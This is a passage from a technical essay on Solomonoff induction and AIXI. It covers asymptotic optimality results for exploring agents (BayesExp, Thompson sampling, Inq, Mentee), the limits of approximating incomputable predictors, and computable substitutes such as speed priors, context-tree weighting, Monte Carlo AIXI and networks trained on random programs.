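Leike and Hutter's agent uses a policy that is within 2^(−t) of the optimum under ξ at step t. The losses from step t onwards add up to at most 2^(1−t), which tends to zero as t grows.

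The second part shows that exploration becomes rare. As Cohen and colleagues explain for BayesExp, a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. The standard weights have infinite entropy, but giving the environments on the list weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on yields an entropy of 2 bits and still includes every environment. With these weights, if environments never end, the agent expects to learn at most 2 bits over its whole life.

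The new agent explores only when some plan would yield more than ε_t bits, and its own plan is at most ε_t/2 worse, so it expects at least ε_t/2 bits from each exploration. With the thresholds in the table, the expected number of explorations by step 10⁸ is at most 2/0.00005, or 40,000. Each lasts at most 917 steps, so the expected share of time spent exploring is at most 37 per cent. By step 10¹², this bound falls to about 0.6 per cent. These expectations are under ξ. They can be larger by a constant factor in the true environment, but the theorem's condition still ensures that the share tends to zero.

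The third part combines the other two. While the agent explores, and for about one horizon before it starts, its value may be far below the best attainable, but the fraction of these steps tends to zero. At all other steps the shortfall itself tends to zero, so the average shortfall does too.

One step of Leike and Hutter's published proof needs a small repair. It keeps the exact test of whether the information value is greater than ε_t, which a limit computation cannot always decide if the two may be equal. The agent can instead start with the answer "no", change it to "yes" when the approximate value rises above ε_t, and change it back only when the approximation falls below ¾ε_t. Because the approximations converge, the answer changes only finitely often. Each exploration then yields at least ε_t/4 expected bits instead of ε_t/2, and the rest of the proof still works.

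The guarantee does not limit the shortfall at any finite time. In the example with a weight of 1/100, thresholds of 1/√t reach one millionth only at step 10¹². At step 10⁴, the same argument gives no useful limit. The agent also does not know the weight of the true environment, so it cannot work out how long it will take to learn.

### Thompson sampling and Inq

Thompson sampling, the method that Wyeth and colleagues' players use in unknown games, also makes a Bayesian agent explore. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws an environment at random, acts as if it were the true one for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

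In the earlier example with two levers, the reward-seeking agent never pulls lever β, because it gives β only a 0.1 chance of being better. With Thompson sampling, the agent pulls β with probability 0.1 in each period, so the probability that it has not tried β after 50 periods is about 0.005. Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. About one draw in a hundred selects an environment other than ν, and the first unpunished departure from π permanently rules out ν.

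Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall at step t tends to zero in every environment of the class. They call this asymptotic optimality *in mean*. Large shortfalls can still occur at arbitrarily late steps, as long as their probability tends to zero. They give no rate of convergence and think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such a large class.

They also bound *regret*, the expected reward that an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Under some assumptions about discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. If mistakes can be permanent, no agent can guarantee this, because a single early mistake may reduce its reward at every later step.

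In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. The 2016 paper limits this impossibility to deterministic policies, which would have to explore infinitely often and for long stretches. The agent Inq avoids the problem by exploring at random. Its probability of exploring increases with how much it expects to learn, and tends to zero as it runs out of things to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. The paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

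### When exploration is fatal

These definitions of asymptotic optimality compare an agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap where every reward is 0, the best attainable value is also 0, so it no longer falls short. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore become weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into traps. They also object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This happens because the threshold ε_t eventually falls below any positive number, while the information the agent expects from a dangerous action need not shrink as long as the action remains untried.

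Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger affects every asymptotically optimal agent, not just BayesExp. They assume that the value the agent can attain in the true environment does not approach 1, the maximum. Suppose that a strongly optimal agent has infinitely many opportunities to take some course of action but takes it only three times. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth attempt and gives a reward of 1 forever after it. This environment is computable, and the agent would have the same experiences in it, so it would never make the fourth attempt there either. Its value would be well below the attainable 1 at infinitely many steps, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must therefore take every such course of action infinitely often.

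Suppose that one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least 1 per cent each time. The probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it tends to zero with further attempts. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

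For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, because rarer ones need not affect the average. This version applies to Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent, which is weakly optimal. The theorem does not determine when the agent will destroy itself, and it implies no danger if every action is reversible. Much reinforcement learning research assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out this danger.

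This makes AIXI's failure to explore look less like a defect. One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But whether its caution is sensible depends on its prior, since the dogmatic prior makes AIXI just as cautious when there is no danger.

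Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When it acts itself, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. If its effective horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor act tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, an approximation of Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

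This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never learn about a rewarding action that the mentor never tries. It also depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything fatal. Even then Mentee is not completely safe, since it may take an action the mentor has never tried if it expects a high enough reward.

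## What an approximation in the limit gives at a finite time

The algorithms behind M's forecasts and behind the limit-computable version of BayesExp keep revising their answers and never mark one as final. Leike and Hutter treat the existence of such an algorithm as the least that an ideal of learning must offer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of models such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI is to show how to solve the problem of learning in theory.
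2. Such a model is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it.
3. Limit-computable functions are the highest level of the arithmetical hierarchy that an ordinary computer can approach.
4. An ideal learner must therefore be limit computable.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter put the second premise more practically, writing that a model without this property could not guide practical research. Both of their papers assume the requirement without defending it at length. Sterkenburg suggests a reason to accept something like it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, the procedures that anyone can follow are those that a Turing machine can carry out, so a function must be computable in principle to count as a method at all. A function that an algorithm can only approximate from below does not meet this standard, but it still has a weaker connection to an explicit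 method, because the algorithm produces better and better approximations.

The third premise is true if approximating a function means producing guesses that converge to each of its values. The requirement is too strict under looser meanings. Exact AIXI is not limit computable for at least one universal mixture, but for every ε > 0 there is a limit-computable policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. A more defensible requirement is that some limit-computable learner does nearly as well as the ideal.

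Leike and Hutter argue only that limit computability is necessary for an ideal. Showing that it is sufficient would take a further argument, because convergence puts no condition on any particular guess. If an algorithm's guesses converge to M's forecasts, they still converge to the same values after we replace the first 10^100 guesses for every forecast with 0. The modified algorithm therefore also meets the definition, but nobody will ever see it produce a guess that depends on the data.

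### Convergence without an error bound

The approximations to a computable number come with an error bound. In the definition that Sterkenburg gives in *Universal Prediction* (2018), the guess at stage s is always less than 2^(−s) away from the number. One such number is π, which is the sum of the series

4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

The partial sums lie alternately above and below π, so the error is always smaller than the next term. After 2,000 terms it is less than 4/4,001, or about 0.001. Adding 2^(s+1) terms is enough to bring the error below 2^(−s), so the number of terms needed for a given accuracy can be worked out before the calculation starts.

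Some sums converge without a computable error bound. Suppose an algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−n) to a total whenever program n halts. The total only rises and never exceeds 2, so it converges. Once it is less than 2^(−20) below its limit, any of the first 20 programs still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−20) and push the total past the limit. With a computable error bound, an algorithm could detect when the total is that close. The same argument works for any number of programs, so the algorithm could solve the halting problem.

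The approximations to M's forecasts have no computable error bound either. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every string and every requested accuracy, how many stages are enough for the guesses to stay that close to the true forecast. Running the approximation for that many stages would give the forecast to the requested accuracy, so M's forecasts would be computable, which Putnam's diagonal argument rules out.

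The diagonal argument even rules out any algorithm whose forecasts are always within 0.49 of M's, because M would give each printed symbol a probability of at most 0.99, and 0.99^t also tends to zero.

The same argument works for any fixed error limit below 1/2. An algorithm can meet a limit of exactly 1/2 by forecasting 1/2 every time. So no algorithm that approximates M's forecasts can guarantee better accuracy than one that ignores the data.

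Sterkenburg points out that a later guess need not even be more accurate than an earlier one. Suppose the search for programs has run for a million steps. Every program that has printed the data so far has gone on to print a 1, so the current guess for the probability of a 1 is 1. Another program, p, has eight times the weight of all these programs together. It printed all but the last symbol of the data early on and has been silent ever since. If no other program changes the result, the true forecast depends on what p does next:

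| What program p does next | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|
| Prints nothing more | 1 |
| Completes the data, then prints a 1 | 1 |
| Completes the data, then prints a 0 | 1/9 |
| Completes the data, then prints nothing more | 1/9 |

Program p might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and print its next symbol only if it finds one. After another million steps without a symbol, we still wouldn't know whether it will ever print one. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) gives the halting problem as the reason no one can implement universal predictors.

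### Deciding when to stop

The trial-and-error procedures of Gold and Putnam answer a fixed question, and someone who uses one can keep waiting for a better answer. A predictor has to answer a new question after every symbol, before the next one arrives. Anyone who predicts with M must therefore decide when to stop the approximation and use the current guess.

A stopping rule might end the approximation when the guess has changed by less than 0.001 over the last million stages, or after a number of stages that grows with the length of the data. If an algorithm can apply the rule, and the rule always leads to a stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor. Like every computable predictor, it fails to learn the adversarial sequence constructed against it. This holds for any computable growth in the number of stages, however fast.

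A stopping rule also fails if it sometimes lets the approximation run forever. Suppose the adversarial program runs against a predictor with such a rule. If the approximation stops after every string the program prints, the program prints an infinite computable sequence that the predictor never learns. If the approximation runs forever after some string x, the program prints nothing beyond x. But x followed by endless zeros is also a computable sequence, and on it the predictor never predicts the symbol after x.

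The forecast goes wrong because the silent program in the table is the adversarial program itself. To choose its next symbol, the adversarial program has to run the approximation until it stops. The approximation in turn runs the adversarial program along with all the others. When the approximation stops, the adversarial program has not yet printed the symbol that would correct the forecast.

More data do not reduce this error. M learns the adversarial sequence because it is computable. If its complexity is 1,000 bits, M's total loss on it is at most about 1,000 bits. M loses more than 0.152 bits each time it gives the correct symbol a probability below 0.9, so this can happen at most about 6,600 times. At every other step of the infinite sequence, M gives the correct symbol a probability of at least 0.9 and the stopped approximation gives it at most 0.5, so the approximation is off by at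 least 0.4.

Sterkenburg describes a dilemma. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, the predictor is no longer universal. If no computable procedure decides this, using M requires a step that no algorithm can carry out, so M remains unattainable. He refers to Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour (1994), who discuss partial computable predictors, which may give no answer on some inputs.

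Stopping at random does not avoid the dilemma. Suppose a rule uses coin flips to decide when to stop and, for every string, eventually stops with probability 1. An algorithm can go through the possible sequences of coin flips until it has covered 99 per cent of the total probability, which gives the average forecast to within 0.01. An adversarial program can then always print a symbol whose average forecast is at most 0.51. The predictor does not learn this sequence with probability 1, because that would require the average forecast for the printed symbol to tend to 1.

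A halting oracle could determine when a guess is close enough, but only by supplying the incomputable step. A person could also make that judgement. If the person's judgement follows an algorithm, the method is no longer universal, and if it does not, the learning depends on an ability that the method does not explain. Putnam's hypothetico-deductive method depends on a similar ability to supply hypotheses, and Sterkenburg asks how we would know whether that ability is incomputable.

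### What longer runs secure

A defender of limit computability can reply that longer runs still bring us closer to M, and Sterkenburg grants that this is true in a clear sense. The usual approximations put bounds on quantities such as the number of computation steps, and they recover M as these bounds grow to infinity.

For any finite set of forecasts, the guesses all eventually come as close to the true values as one likes and stay that close. For example, there are about two million binary strings of up to 20 symbols, and each has a stage after which the guess stays within 0.001 of M's forecast. If k is the latest of these stages, a program that contains the number k can calculate M's forecasts for all of these strings to within 0.001. So for any limit on task length and any chosen accuracy, some computable predictor matches M to that accuracy.

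But no algorithm can find a suitable k for every length, because we could then use it to compute M's forecasts to within 0.001 for all strings. The required k also exceeds every computable function of the length at infinitely many lengths. If it exceeded some computable function at only finitely many lengths, a program could find a suitable k for every length by storing those exceptions in a table and using the function for the rest.

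The defender can add that, for any finite set of computable hypotheses, the approximation includes all of them from some point on. A fixed step limit is not enough for this, since no program can print more than a million symbols in a million steps. Suppose the limit grows with the length of the data, and the predictor always chooses the symbol backed by the greater total weight of programs found so far. If a 20-bit program prints the true sequence and always does so within the limit, the correct symbol has a weight of at least 2^(−20) at every prediction.

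Wrong symbols can match this weight at only finitely many positions. Once a program prints a wrong symbol, it no longer matches the data, so it adds to the weight of a wrong symbol at most once. The weights of the wrong symbols at all positions therefore add up to at most 1. At most 2^20 of these weights, about a million, can be as large as 2^(−20), so the predictor makes at most that many wrong guesses. To cover several sequences at once, the time limit only has to be long enough for the slowest of their programs.

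If someone can list the possible sequences in advance, a simple mixture over them gives a much better guarantee. With 1,000 sequences of equal weight, a predictor that follows the majority of those still consistent with the data makes at most nine wrong guesses, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining sequences. The approximation to M, however, also covers sequences nobody has thought of, as long as some program prints them within the limit. Legg's result on sequences with a computable time limit shows that this class is large.

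The reply therefore gives a strong guarantee to anyone who can name a time limit within which the true sequence can be computed. Every computable sequence has such a limit, but no single computable limit works for all of them, and the guesses' convergence to M does not help in choosing one. People who choose different limits may also continue to disagree, because different computable approximations do not always converge with one another (Neth 2023, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*).

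## Computable substitutes and what each gives up

Any computable substitute for M fails to learn some of the patterns that M learns, but its designer can choose which ones to give up. Some substitutes limit how long each program may run. Others replace the set of all programs with a smaller set that is easy to sum over. A third kind is a neural network trained on the output of random programs.

### Fixed limits on length and time

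The most direct substitute adds limits to the definition of M. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses three: a program may have at most L bits, it may run for at most s steps, and its output ends after n symbols. The resulting prior M_{s,L,n}(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x within these limits. An algorithm can run every program of at most L bits for up to s steps, so it can calculate the sum exactly.

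M's loss bound still holds within the limits. If a 20-bit program prints the data in time, the prior gives the whole string a probability of at least 2^(−20), so the total loss is at most 20 bits and the predictor makes at most 20 wrong guesses. A step limit that grows with the data gives a much weaker bound for the same program, about a million wrong guesses, because each forecast comes from a slightly different prior and the losses no longer add up to the logarithm of a single probability.

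The fixed prior gives probability 0 to every string longer than n, and to every string whose programs are all too long or too slow. Computing it with L = 100 also requires running up to 2^101 programs, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

### Levin search and the speed priors

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, doesn't fix a time limit in advance. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as a series of phases. In phase i, the search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program therefore gets half as many steps for each extra bit of length, and twice as many with each new phase.

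A program p that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i that is at least |p| + log₂ t. For a 20-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps, this is phase 30. If the programs are self-delimiting, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the search finds this program within about two billion steps, counting all 30 phases.

Levin search works well when one can recognise a solution, as with the factors of a large number. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) gives the search time as 2^ℓ · T, where T is the solution's running time and ℓ is the length of its code. Each bit saved halves the search time, so the article recommends shortening the code by learning from earlier solutions. Giving a short name to a routine that appears in many of them shortens later programs that use it.

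Prediction offers no such test, because a program that fits all the data so far may still print the wrong symbol next. A predictor therefore needs weights for all the programs that fit. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a set of weights that favours fast programs in 2002 and called it the *speed prior*. Filan and colleagues write it as S_Fast and add a variant, S_Kt. Up to a constant factor, the two are

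S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x) and S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sums run over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to do so. S_Kt differs from M only in dividing by the running time. S_Fast also counts the length of the program twice, which can reverse the order of two programs:

| Program | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
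| 20 bits, 2^40 steps | 2^(−20) | 2^(−60) | 2^(−80) |
| 40 bits, 2^10 steps | 2^(−40) | 2^(−50) | 2^(−90) |

Dividing each program's weight by its running time gives an error bound, which approximations to M lack. The programs that need more than t steps to print x together add at most 1/t to S_Kt(x), so running every program for t steps gives the value to within 1/t.

This calculation is slow because the values are small. A string of n symbols may have a probability of only about 2^(−n), and getting the error below that takes about 2^n steps per program. In 2^n steps a program can read 2^n bits, and there are 2^(2^n) inputs of that length. Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt is computable in doubly exponential time. S_Fast needs only exponential time because it penalizes length twice, which makes very long programs negligible. If the data come from a sequence computable in polynomial time,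 S_Fast takes polynomial time and S_Kt takes exponential time.

For such sequences, S_Kt predicts almost as well as M. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols within n² steps. S_Kt then gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n², so its total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound is about 140 bits for a million symbols and 160 bits for a billion, while M's bound stays at 100 bits plus a constant. The bound for S_Fast is 200 + 2 log₂ n bits.

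This also explains why neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, an algorithm could print its adversarial sequence in polynomial time. The prior would then lose at least nearly one bit on every symbol of that sequence, which contradicts the logarithmic bound on its total loss.

Filan and colleagues extend the result for S_Kt to random sources whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. If a predictor that knows the source makes L errors on average in n steps, one that uses S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more on average, where D grows in proportion to log n. With L = 500,000 and D = 100, the bound is about 14,300 extra errors. The average excess per step tends to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. S_Kt therefore has no counterpart to Solomonoff's theorem that the total squared error is finite, and it has no guarantee for sources whose probabilities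 take longer than polynomial time to estimate.

In 2016 it was still an open question whether S_Fast predicts random sources well. Grau-Moya and colleagues give some reason for doubt in a remark about a prior with weights 4^(−|p|), which has the same double penalty on length as S_Fast but ignores running time. On fair coin flips, this prior gives the symbol that comes next a probability below 1/3 infinitely often. S_Fast also divides by running time, which might change this result, so the remark does not settle the question.

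*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) presents quantum algorithms for calculating a speed prior faster. One reduces the running time to about its square root. Another is exponentially faster but gives a cruder approximation. The main obstacle is again that the probabilities are tiny, so the error may be larger than the result without a great many trials.

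### AIXItl and its proofs

Hutter introduced AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, in the same 2000 work as AIXI itself. It considers all programs of at most l bits that need at most t computation steps per action. At each turn, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, so a program that always output the maximum estimate would always be chosen. No algorithm can compute the true values to check these estimates. AIXItl therefore first searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system, and admits only programs for which it finds a proof that their estimates are never too high.

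After this search, each action takes about t · 2^l steps, which is more than 10³³ when l = 100 and t = 1,000. The search happens only once, but its running time grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by proven estimates, as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its estimates are never too high. The proof requirement excludes programs that act well for reasons nobody can prove briefly. For example, AIXItl would never use the moves of a strong chess program with no provable estimate of its results. The program could qualify by always estimating 0, which is never too high, but AIXItl would then prefer any qualifying program with a positive estimate.

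### Context-tree weighting and Monte Carlo AIXI

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, is a mixture over a much smaller class of sources, and an ordinary computer can calculate it exactly. In these sources, the probability of the next symbol depends on at most the last D symbols, and the number that matter can vary. For example, the probability may depend only on the last symbol when that symbol is a 0, but on the last two when it is a 1. A binary tree represents these contexts, and each leaf has its own probability that the next symbol is a 1.

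Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the prior as a random process that builds such a tree. The process starts from a single node and, with probability 1/2, splits it into two longer contexts; otherwise it stops there. It repeats this for every new node down to depth D. At each leaf, if a zeros and b ones have followed that context so far, the prior over the unknown probability gives a forecast of (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) that the next bit is 1.

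There are five trees of depth at most 2, 677 of depth at most 4 and more than 200 billion of depth at most 6. The method sums over all of them without listing them. For each context s above the maximum depth, it calculates

P(s) = ½ · (probability if s is a leaf) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s),

where P(s) is the probability of the symbols that followed s in the data. At depth D, only the leaf term remains, with its full weight. A new symbol affects only the contexts that match the most recent data, at most D + 1 of them, so each update takes time proportional to D.

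Suppose D is 1, the data are 01010101, and we treat the symbol before the data as a 0. One tree ignores the previous symbol. It counts four zeros and four ones, so it puts the probability of a 0 next at 1/2. The other tree keeps separate counts for each previous symbol. After a 1, it counts three zeros and no ones, so it puts the probability of a 0 next at 7/8. This tree also gave the data eight times the probability the first tree did. The weights are therefore 1/9 and 8/9, and the mixture puts the probability of a 0 next at 5/6.

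Context-tree weighting keeps the loss bound for its own class. Its excess loss is at most one bit for each node of the true tree, plus about ½ log₂ n + 1 bits for each leaf to learn its probability from the n symbols seen there. For a tree with two leaves and a million symbols in total, the excess loss is at most about 24 bits.

A mixture of predictors that see only the last D symbols cannot learn a pattern that requires counting further than D. One example is the sequence with a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zeros elsewhere. Once the gaps exceed D, the last D symbols before every 1 are all zeros. The frequency of ones in that context tends to zero, so the mixture predicts a 0 and misses every later 1. Solomonoff's predictor M makes only finitely many errors on this sequence.

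In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that replaces AIXI's universal mixture with a form of context-tree weighting that predicts percepts from earlier actions and percepts. The agent plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of searching all of them, and it tries actions more often if they have done well in earlier samples.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests its agent on nine problems, including small mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man that gives the agent a limited view. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper in the next round. Scissors breaks even on average but loses to rock a third of the time, and each such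 loss is followed by a certain win. These certain wins make up one round in four, so the best possible average is 0.25 points per round. In the poker game, against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, per hand.

The agent's average reward came close to the best possible in the eight problems where the best was known, although it needed a million rounds or more in some of them. With more samples, its plans approach the best ones under its own model, but that model covers only environments with a short memory.

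### Networks trained on random programs

One can train a network to imitate a mixture instead of computing the mixture directly. Suppose a network learns to predict flips of many different coins, each with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule, which adapts to each coin, has the lowest average logarithmic loss on such data. A network that reaches this minimum will therefore make the same forecasts, adapting to each coin even though its weights are fixed after training.

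Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review the general result in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, the predictor that minimizes the average loss is the Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each is drawn. A trained network matches this mixture if it can represent it and training finds the minimum.

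Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs. They proved that the statistics of the resulting data converge to the normalised version of M_{s,L,n}, and to M_norm as the limits s, L and n grow. Whether a network trained on this data also converges depends on the same two conditions, which they call unrealistic.

Their programs used a language with seven instructions, which move along a tape, change the number in the current cell, form loops and print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. For comparison, they trained networks on the kind of sources that context-tree weighting covers, and on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

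The experiments compared five types of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next: a plain version, an LSTM (designed to retain information for longer), one with an added stack, and one with an added tape. The fifth was the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which can look back at all earlier symbols in its window. The largest transformer had six layers. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

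On the sources with limited memory, the largest transformer matched context-tree weighting, which is optimal for such sources, and the largest LSTM came close. The largest transformer also did best on the 15 tasks. Larger networks generally had lower losses.

Nobody can calculate M's loss on the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on M's. They took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and converted the remaining length into bits. A program of 20 instructions gives a bound of 20 · log₂ 7, or about 56 bits. All the networks did better than this bound, but they may still have done worse than Solomonoff induction, whose loss could be far below the bound if much shorter programs print the same sequence.

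The networks did worse when the test sequences had 1,024 symbols instead of 256. The transformers deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their losses were often ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs did best on the longer sequences. Solomonoff's theorem covers infinite sequences, so accuracy on long sequences is a large part of what the substitute loses.

Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, which suggests they had learned some generally useful patterns. The training data were mostly monotonous, since only about one program in 5,000 printed anything irregular. A different way of sampling programs raised this share to one in 40. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the prior stays universal after such a change under mild conditions, but they had not yet retrained the networks on the new data.

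They do not claim that the networks are universal. A network of fixed depth performs a limited number of sequential operations per symbol, while a program may need s of them. Without shortcuts, a network would need about s layers to imitate that program.

### How small errors affect the guarantee

A trained network will be at least slightly worse than the mixture it imitates. In their October 2026 preprint, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee remains despite this gap. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and checked and revised them themselves.

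Let η be the average number of bits by which the network's total loss exceeds the mixture's, for sequences drawn from the mixture. Averaged over all sources according to their weights, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.7η. For a single source with weight w, however, the bound on the network's total error is proportional to

log₂(1/w) + η/w.

With Solomonoff's weights, the second term is about η · 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that the error can be this large for infinitely many sources.

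To see why, consider a source that always prints the same sequence, and let q be the mixture's probability for some beginning of that sequence. Replace the next N forecasts after that beginning with 50–50 forecasts. A sequence drawn from the mixture starts this way with probability q, so the change raises the average loss by at most qN bits. On the chosen source, however, all N forecasts are bad. If the allowed increase η is 0.001 bits, about 1,000 forecasts can be spoiled when q is 2^(−20), and about a million when q is 2^(−30).

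No computable predictor can keep η finite over infinite sequences if the mixture covers all computable sources. A finite η would limit the predictor's total error on each source, so the predictor would learn every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument rules out. Li and Teng's result can still apply to computable predictors on sequences of a fixed length, but η must then grow at least in proportion to the length. This growth may be too slow to notice, because its rate depends on the weight of the predictor's adversarial sequence, which may be far below 2^(−1,000).

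The result also bounds the error when the test sources differ from the training sources. If no source is more than C times as likely in testing as in training, the average excess error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. Testing only on a family of sources that makes up 1 per cent of the training data gives C = 100, and giving that family a larger share of the training data lowers the bound. Changing the universal machine can have a much greater effect. If the two machines' program lengths differ by up to 20 bits, the bound multiplies η by up to 4^20, about a trillion.

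### Claims about language models

These theorems concern networks trained on samples from a known mixture. Language models learn from human-written text, and nobody has specified a mixture of programs that produces it. Claims that language models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rest partly on analogy.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt may be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues write that such models may be among the most practical approximations so far. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) presents Solomonoff induction as equivalent to the best possible compression, which its network tries to approximate. Stating this aim does not prove how close the network comes to it.

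*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the claim that these models approximate Solomonoff induction. A model can reach a low loss by learning statistical regularities, so a low loss does not show that it weights each program p by 2^(−|p|). For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor that relies on the frequencies of digits and short blocks can barely compress them.

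Other evidence comes from untrained networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave a network random weights and measured how often it computed different functions. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, and the probabilities roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity, because it shows a bias towards what one kind of compressor can shorten. He adds that every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's prior for some universal machine and some limits, so saying that networks approximate it means little until someone specifies the machine.

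Some evidence goes against the Bayesian account. If the order of the data carries no information, as with coin flips, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not change on average when it extends the data with its own samples. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models, according to Genewein and colleagues, who reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which real models do not reach.

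Experiments on compression also show limits. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio. The models were good at compressing the types of data they had trained on, but generally poor at compressing new types. The researchers also point out that large pretrained models compress worse than standard algorithms if the compressed size includes the model itself.

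### The substitutes compared

| Method | Hypotheses covered | Cost | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M with fixed limits | Programs of at most L bits and s steps | Up to about 2^(L+1) · s steps | Total loss no greater than the length of the program behind the data | All predictions beyond n symbols; longer or slower programs |
| Levin search | All programs, short and fast ones first | About 2^(program length) · running time | Finds any solution that one can check | Gives no forecasts |
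| Speed prior S_Kt | All programs, with less weight for slow ones | Doubly exponential time | Average excess error tends to zero for polynomial-time sources | Finite total error; slower sources |
| Speed prior S_Fast | The same, with length counted twice | Exponential time | At most logarithmically many errors on polynomial-time sequences without randomness | The same as S_Kt, and no proof for random sources |
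| AIXItl | Policies of at most l bits and t steps per action | About t · 2^l steps per action, after a search for proofs | At least as good as any policy with a short proof of its value | Good policies without a short proof |
| Context-tree weighting | Sources that depend on at most the last D symbols | Time proportional to D per symbol | Excess loss grows only with the logarithm of the data's length | Patterns that need a longer memory |
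| Monte Carlo AIXI | Environments with a short memory | Context-tree weighting plus a chosen number of samples | Plans approach the best ones for its model as samples increase | AIXI's coverage of all computable environments |
| Networks trained on random programs | The programs sampled, within fixed limits | Training, then a fixed amount of work per symbol | Forecasts of the limited prior, if training reaches the minimum | Any proven guarantee for an actual network; reliability on longer sequences |

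## Whether an incomputable predictor can serve as an ideal

Advocates of Solomonoff induction regard M as the ideal that its computable substitutes imitate. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, his name for the method, can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

An ideal can serve at least three purposes. It can be a target that designers try to approach, a standard for measuring how far a predictor falls short, or a proof that a goal involves no contradiction. Most objections to M concern its use as a target.

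### Solomonoff's defence of incomputability

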